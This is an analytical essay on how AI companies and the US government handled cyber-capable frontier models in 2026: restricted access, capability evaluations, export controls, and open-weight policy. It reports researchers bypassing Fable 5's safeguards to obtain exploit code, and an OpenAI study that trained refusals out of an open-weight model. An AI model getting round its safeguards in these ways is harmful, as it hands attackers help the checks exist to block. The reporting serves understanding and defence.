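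Both companies kept their models on servers that they or their cloud partners controlled, so they could cut off a user but could not take back flaws the user had already found or exploits the user had saved. Revoking access also depends on noticing the misuse. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests, and for those who reached its models through another company's platform, because it could see less of what they were doing. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

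### The argument for a head start

Anthropic argues that a few months of restricted access would let the owners of the most important software patch it before the model becomes widely available. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The researchers expect language models to favor defenders in the long run too, because developers will be able to fix bugs before they ship code. In the short term, attackers could gain more if laboratories release such models carelessly.

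A head start helps defenders only if they use it to repair their software. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These are large companies with security staff who can fix their own code.

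Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that most were still within the usual 90 days for a fix and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Finding flaws had become much easier, but there were now too few people to check the reports and write the fixes. Giving the model to more bug hunters would not have solved that problem and could have made it worse.

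Patches also create a risk. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack any system whose owner hasn't installed it. Better models shorten the time this takes. So even a successful head start may leave a small hospital that takes three months to update in more danger than before, though it makes a bank that updates overnight safer.

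### The argument against a short list

The main objection to Glasswing is that most of the initial named partners were already among the best-defended companies in the world. Town councils, regional hospitals and small software companies have fewer security specialists and more to gain from a model that can do specialists' work. If attackers get similar models before these organizations do, the restriction will have helped well-defended companies while leaving more vulnerable ones exposed. The partner list also had commercial value for Anthropic, which was introducing its most expensive model to some of its largest potential customers and to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

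Anthropic's best reply is that small organizations mostly run other people's software. A hospital can't repair Windows or the Linux kernel, but it benefits when Microsoft or the kernel's maintainers do. By that reasoning, 50 well-chosen organizations can protect billions of people, and adding a thousand small ones would protect few more people. This argument is persuasive for shared software, but less so for programs an organization writes itself and systems it has set up badly.

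Anthropic partly conceded the point within two months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If both predictions were right, a list of 200 could only be a temporary measure.

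The dispute was also about how Anthropic presented itself. In the week after the Mythos announcement, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported on a staff memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. Dresser wrote that Anthropic's story relied on fear, restriction and the belief that "a small group of elites" should control AI, and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Her criticism was a harsher version of the worry in Altman's *Our principles* about a handful of companies controlling superintelligence. After a man threw a firebomb at his house, Altman asked everyone in the debate to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI.

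Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied publicly that this was not Anthropic's story and that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing the company when cooperation on safety was urgent. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Altman had warned for a decade that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Dresser's charge about elites was also hard to reconcile with the aim Anthropic stated in its announcement, which was to make models like Mythos widely available once they were safe. The charge about fear is harder to judge. Anthropic certainly gained attention by describing a model as too dangerous to sell, but it could still have been right about the danger.

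### Whether the gap was real

The best early check on Anthropic's claims came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second, averaging 16 steps. The institute had also tested GPT-5.4, but not the Cyber version.

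The institute described the results as continued improvement on individual challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. That supports Anthropic's emphasis on complete attacks, but suggests a smaller improvement than 181 exploits against two. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

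The institute tested a newer version in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish a second simulation, in 3 of 10. It did better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in late April. But according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, both models were well ahead of the institute's forecast that cyber abilities would double every 4.7 months. Anthropic probably had the stronger model, but OpenAI was close enough that withholding Mythos Preview could give defenders only limited time.

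The security expert Bruce Schneier was much more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also thought it strange that developers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

The British tests don't settle Schneier's first point, because they measured attacks on purpose-built systems, not the search for unknown flaws in real software. The most relevant evidence comes from Mozilla. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Some of that difference may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time. Anthropic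 acknowledged that public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The evidence for a large gap between Mythos Preview and public models is therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

### What happened to both programs

Anthropic restricted this class of model for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic changed course within days after critics discovered that it was quietly downgrading certain requests. The federal government soon suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

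The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the release as proof that the original warning had been a publicity exercise. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complained that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and compared the episode to GPT-2 in 2019, noting that some of the same people had been involved. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards, so the release was not a reversal in itself. The speed is harder to explain, because Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing, on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were robust enough.

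OpenAI kept fairly tight limits on access to its most permissive models. It made GPT-5.5 available through Trusted Access and, on 7 May, announced a limited preview of a specialized version in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). In August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, it added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its wider security project, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only. It later limited the cyber abilities of its more powerful Astra model.

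On 3 September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services, in an attempt to reach defenders whom a short list would miss. This addresses small defenders' needs more directly than an identity check does, because a hospital without security staff needs help using the model as well as permission to use it.

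Anthropic moved toward OpenAI's approach in the autumn. It had already let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 and, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, announced a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. On 6 October 2026, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* introduced three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into it.

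The difference between tiers is large. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Independent researchers and maintainers can apply only for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's support pages. This gives them a route to access that they lacked in April, but the most useful version still goes to organizations. An attacker who fooled the Red Team check would also get nearly all the help the safeguards were meant to block.

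By October, OpenAI was making the same argument about timing that Anthropic had made in April. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, described a "defender's window", a limited period for strengthening protections before advanced attack tools become widely available. Both companies also signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter asking for a global surge in cyber defense.

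Anthropic reported in October that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic and its partners had so far rated more than 33,000 flaws as high or critical, including some from Anthropic's separate open-source scans. These figures count confirmed flaws, whether or not they had been fixed, and rely partly on a survey of partners. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked at 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited two, according to The Hacker News. His count is weak evidence that the head start worked, because defenders could have patched the others in time or most of them could never have been much use to an attacker.

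## Government approval of new models in June and July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own access plans in April, but in June the Trump administration took over some decisions about access. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to customers whose names officials had seen. Within weeks it let both companies go ahead. Congress had not passed a law making anyone responsible for approving models, and both companies had just published proposals for one.

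| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI; OpenAI publishes its federal blueprint |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected users of Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
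| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order

On his first day back in office, Trump had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. Mythos Preview changed attitudes in Washington. By May, according to Tech Policy Press, some officials were comparing their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

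The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Participation was voluntary, and under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

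### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI wanted the government to do more than this. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same day, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's short introductory post, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), divided the plan into three parts.

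In the first part, Congress would turn the requirements that the state laws share into national rules. Developers would have to test their models for risks from cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, for loss of human control, and for progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. They would also have to add safeguards, explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, and publish reports with sensitive details removed. In the second part, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would evaluate the most capable models before release and develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. The third part was a plan to strengthen the country's biodefense, cybersecurity and other defenses against attacks that use AI.

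OpenAI justified the federal role by citing resources that no company has, such as classified intelligence and the government's weapons expertise. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that CAISI's staff and tools would limit how useful the evaluation was. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI was running on $15 million a year and needed $84 million to carry out the administration's AI plan.

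The institute also found a gap in the reporting rules. Developers could withhold information to protect security or trade secrets, which could cover almost anything. The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so it would not catch an incomplete report. The institute wanted companies to file the full report with a regulator.

There is a reasonable case for an evaluator without a veto. Without an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, an agency that blocked a model on those grounds would rely heavily on its own judgment, and a mistaken ban does much more damage than a mistaken recommendation. But a company in a close race could ignore a correct recommendation. The only remaining check would then be liability after the harm, which the blueprint covers in a single principle.

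On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that would go further, with the power to slow frontier development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. OpenAI had not proposed letting an American agency stop individual models.

### What Amodei proposed

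*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published two days later, began by explaining why Anthropic had not asked for such rules before. In 2023 and 2024 the company already feared that AI might help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own. It did not know what form those dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong things. Amodei said Anthropic had made this mistake in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily consume 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Congress cannot rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence.

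He then argued that Mythos Preview had provided the evidence by showing that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if they are made badly. He wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

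Under his plan, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated AI research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.

A government agency could do the testing itself or authorize private organizations to do it and inspect their work. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

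Amodei saw that officials could abuse such a power. He limited it to the four risks, tied each decision to the outside assessment, and asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though the essay does not specify the measures. He also argued that AI was becoming too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and suggested that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

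This was a large change from transparency laws, under which a company can publish an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 because it let the state act before any harm had occurred, which is the purpose of an aviation-style regulator. Amodei justified the change by saying that the risks had become clear enough to test for, which is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control. He added that governments might later have to treat the most powerful systems more like nuclear material than airplanes, but thought it too early to write those rules.

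The Next Web was skeptical of both companies, which had issued these warnings while launching stronger models, giving away usage to attract developers and filing to go public. It suggested that policy papers cost nothing and might serve as "reputational insurance". That criticism is fair for a general warning but weaker for Amodei's proposal, which would let the government take Anthropic's main product off the market, although he published it the day after Fable 5 went on sale.

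### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

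The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which drew on Reuters' reporting.

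Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown found that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's servers does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

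The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and that nobody could release a new frontier model if one narrow trick were enough to recall a product.

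Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them, and every model tested could write the exploit, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but they make the Amazon finding look like a poor reason for a worldwide ban. The best argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a small hole in Fable's safeguards might have given users access to abilities that no weaker model had. A week before the launch, Anthropic had conceded that it lacked robust enough safeguards. Commerce did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether officials feared this.

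On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted organizations from the controls on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

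By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the ban was weak from the start.

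Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that Commerce might not have resorted to export controls if such a scale had existed.

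### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The same day, according to The Information, Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

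The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. In a memo that Quartz (2026) quoted, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the process more mildly in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback. The difference matters because a company can ignore feedback. Altman's memo to his own staff is probably the better guide to how the process felt inside OpenAI.

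Nobody cited a legal power for any of this, and OpenAI called its participation voluntary. It had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. But it had just seen how quickly Commerce could shut down a rival's product. OpenAI's safety framework did not require the delay. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chrome, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but never completed one, so the company judged that the model had not reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

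OpenAI politely objected in its launch post that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and businesses. It also repeated its belief in broad access. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government approved the release on 7 July, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, and Altman called the review "a very productive process" that both sides could improve next time.

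Neither company got what it had proposed. OpenAI had suggested an evaluation that could not stop a release, but it held its model back for almost two weeks at the government's request. Within two days of Anthropic's call for a government power to block releases, the government blocked one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's complaint was consistent with its proposal, because it had asked for a power defined by Congress and its June statement repeated that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 30 June Anthropic was warmer toward the administration, but it still wanted regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. Bove called the result an uneasy truce and noted that a company about to sell shares had good reason to avoid another fight. Bove also cited Politico's reporting that Amodei had earlier refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

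### Discretion without a statute

The administration could say that it had no licensing system because it had never written one down. The White House official claimed that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the text only prevents officials from using that section of the order to create it. The order did not change Commerce's older powers over exports. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, similarly criticized the lack of consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power.

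Without rules, it is also hard to tell a fair decision from a political one. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic again. The treatment of GPT-5.6 counts against that theory, since a source told Axios that officials were doing this with every model "of that caliber". But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after launching. Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, rather than a grudge over the Pentagon, could explain the difference. Published reasons would have helped settle the question and given a company that suspected favoritism something specific to challenge in court.

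The argument for the improvised approach is that it was fast. Congress might have taken years to pass a law, and officials believed they had a security problem that week. Both reviews took less than three weeks, and one produced a better safeguard. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the administration was now doing the right thing, "but we should never have been here", because Congress had failed to build any foundation for it.

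Acting quickly harmed people outside the negotiations. The order cut off the security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws, and most of them waited at least two weeks to regain access. It also cut off allies, and Britain's government began to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security.

A statute would not necessarily have changed the decision about Fable 5. Cyberattacks are one of Amodei's four risks, so a regulator with the powers he proposed could also have withdrawn the model. But it would have needed an outside assessment first, and Anthropic's tests suggest that a competent assessor would have found little in Amazon's report. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could have criticized the safeguards while the model stayed on sale. In August the advocacy group ARI proposed a third design. It complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*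 that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Under ARI's design, a regulator would set public safety standards, and the government could intervene in an emergency only if a court could promptly review its action. The government could still act almost as quickly, but officials would have to explain their decisions soon afterward.

### The "DMV for AI"

The strongest opponents of Amodei's regulator thought any such agency would hold the industry back. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker attributed this to several people he trusted. Anthropic called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, arguing that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet.

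Amodei replied in a long post on X, which Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Amodei thought Silicon Valley libertarians were wrong to assume that all regulation protects big companies, and that people who see it simply as a check on corporate power also oversimplified. He said Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with low revenue or small training budgets. He also wanted rules that left room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

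Sacks replied that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state driver's license offices known for their long lines. He said models would wait a long time for approval while China's developers faced no such limits. He added that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considered it too powerful to centralize.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took Amodei's side. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops heavily and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and that most people are glad that drivers need licenses. He also pointed out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison counters the claim that regulation must destroy competition, but it is weaker against the worry about queues, because inspectors do not test every new dish before a restaurant can serve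 it. China's labeling rules also do not slow a launch the way a mandatory safety test would.

A deadline is a better answer to the queues, and OpenAI's blueprint included one, but Amodei's essay did not. Sacks's objection also applies to what the administration had already done without an agency. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, OpenAI waited 13 days to launch GPT-5.6 publicly, and neither company could look up what it had to do to get approval.

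## Open-weight models and chip exports

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's June order on the day it arrived because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody could carry out such an order against an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. OpenAI's slogan about putting AI in as many hands as possible could mean publishing open-weight models or supplying other countries with American models and the chips to run them. OpenAI has done more of both than Anthropic, but far less than the slogan suggests.

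### Using a service and owning a copy

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. People who use ChatGPT or Claude never receive that file, so OpenAI and Anthropic can screen requests, improve their safeguards quickly or close an account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to their own machines, and the developer cannot see what they do with the copies. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further on material they choose), which can stop it from refusing requests.

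Those same features protect users from the developer. A company that can cut off an attacker can also cut off everyone else, by its own choice or under government pressure. The June shutdown of Mythos 5, for example, would not have interrupted a security team running an open-weight model on its own hardware.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. OpenAI published those of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept its main language models closed for years afterward. In March 2025, Altman conceded that the company may have been on the "wrong side of history", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only reasoning models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify the models and build products on them.

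In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI argued that its open-weight models would help small organizations, and governments that cannot let their data leave the country. It also called AI models "a form of soft power", because countries that adopt American models would also be choosing American standards. Altman admitted that competition from Chinese open models such as DeepSeek had influenced the decision to release the models, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*.

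Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests, although a determined attacker would train the refusals away. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained it further in hacking, and in biology with web browsing.

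The biology training worked better than the hacking training. In OpenAI's tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one measure and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biological risk. The hacking training made little difference. The altered model still did worse than o3 and, like every model tested, failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints.

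Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. They had not given the competing open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledged that their training data was limited and that better tools might have drawn more out of the model.

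This was a much better test than counting refusals, and the results gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for releasing the model, but they don't provide a rule for stronger models. If each developer checks only that its model is little worse than the last open release, a series of small increases in risk can lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

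### What the two companies asked for in July 2026

Eleven months later, the most important open model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot unveiled it on 17 July 2026 and promised to release its weights within ten days, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. The model rivaled the best American ones. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarizing New York Times reporting, reported that the administration's options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs.

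According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. The Information reported that they were also lobbying for the government's new review process to cover models from American competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of those competitors wanted officials to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable.

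OpenAI sent mixed signals in public. Dean Ball, by then its head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. He also warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism". But on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to Forlini's (2026) *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. A few days later, OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promoted. Its signatories, eventually more than 270 companies and organizations, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

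OpenAI asked for a "coherent national framework" that would let the government evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get powerful tools to cyber defenders. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that the company had not explained how this framework would apply to open models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI also warned against distillation.

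Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July Anthropic published a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect his company from competition, he argued, but criminals and hostile states would ignore it. He asked for three things:

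- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger action against smuggling;
- measures to deter large-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei's denial and the reports of lobbying can both be accurate, since a company can seek restrictions on Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights. Amodei and OpenAI still differed most clearly over testing and over who benefits from open models. Amodei wanted tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment to be compulsory everywhere, except for less capable models. OpenAI's June blueprint gave federal testers only an advisory role. An advisory role might be enough for a model on a company's servers, which the company can withdraw if the testers' warnings prove right, but open weights can't be withdrawn after release, so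 any harm has to be prevented beforehand.

Amodei's rule would apply the same tests to open and closed models but could affect them differently. The developer of a closed model that fails can add safeguards and try again, but the developer of an open model may have no way to pass if users can remove the safeguards. Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and he pointed to research on training methods that might make them safer. Unless those methods work, a mandatory test could keep the strongest models closed even if no law mentioned open weights. The test would also do little about a model like Kimi K3 unless China joined in. Amodei acknowledged this and thought China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it would benefit too.

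### The case for open models, and the reply

The letter's signatories argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data at home and avoid depending on one supplier. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put useful pressure on prices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to those models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models much more freely than closed ones.

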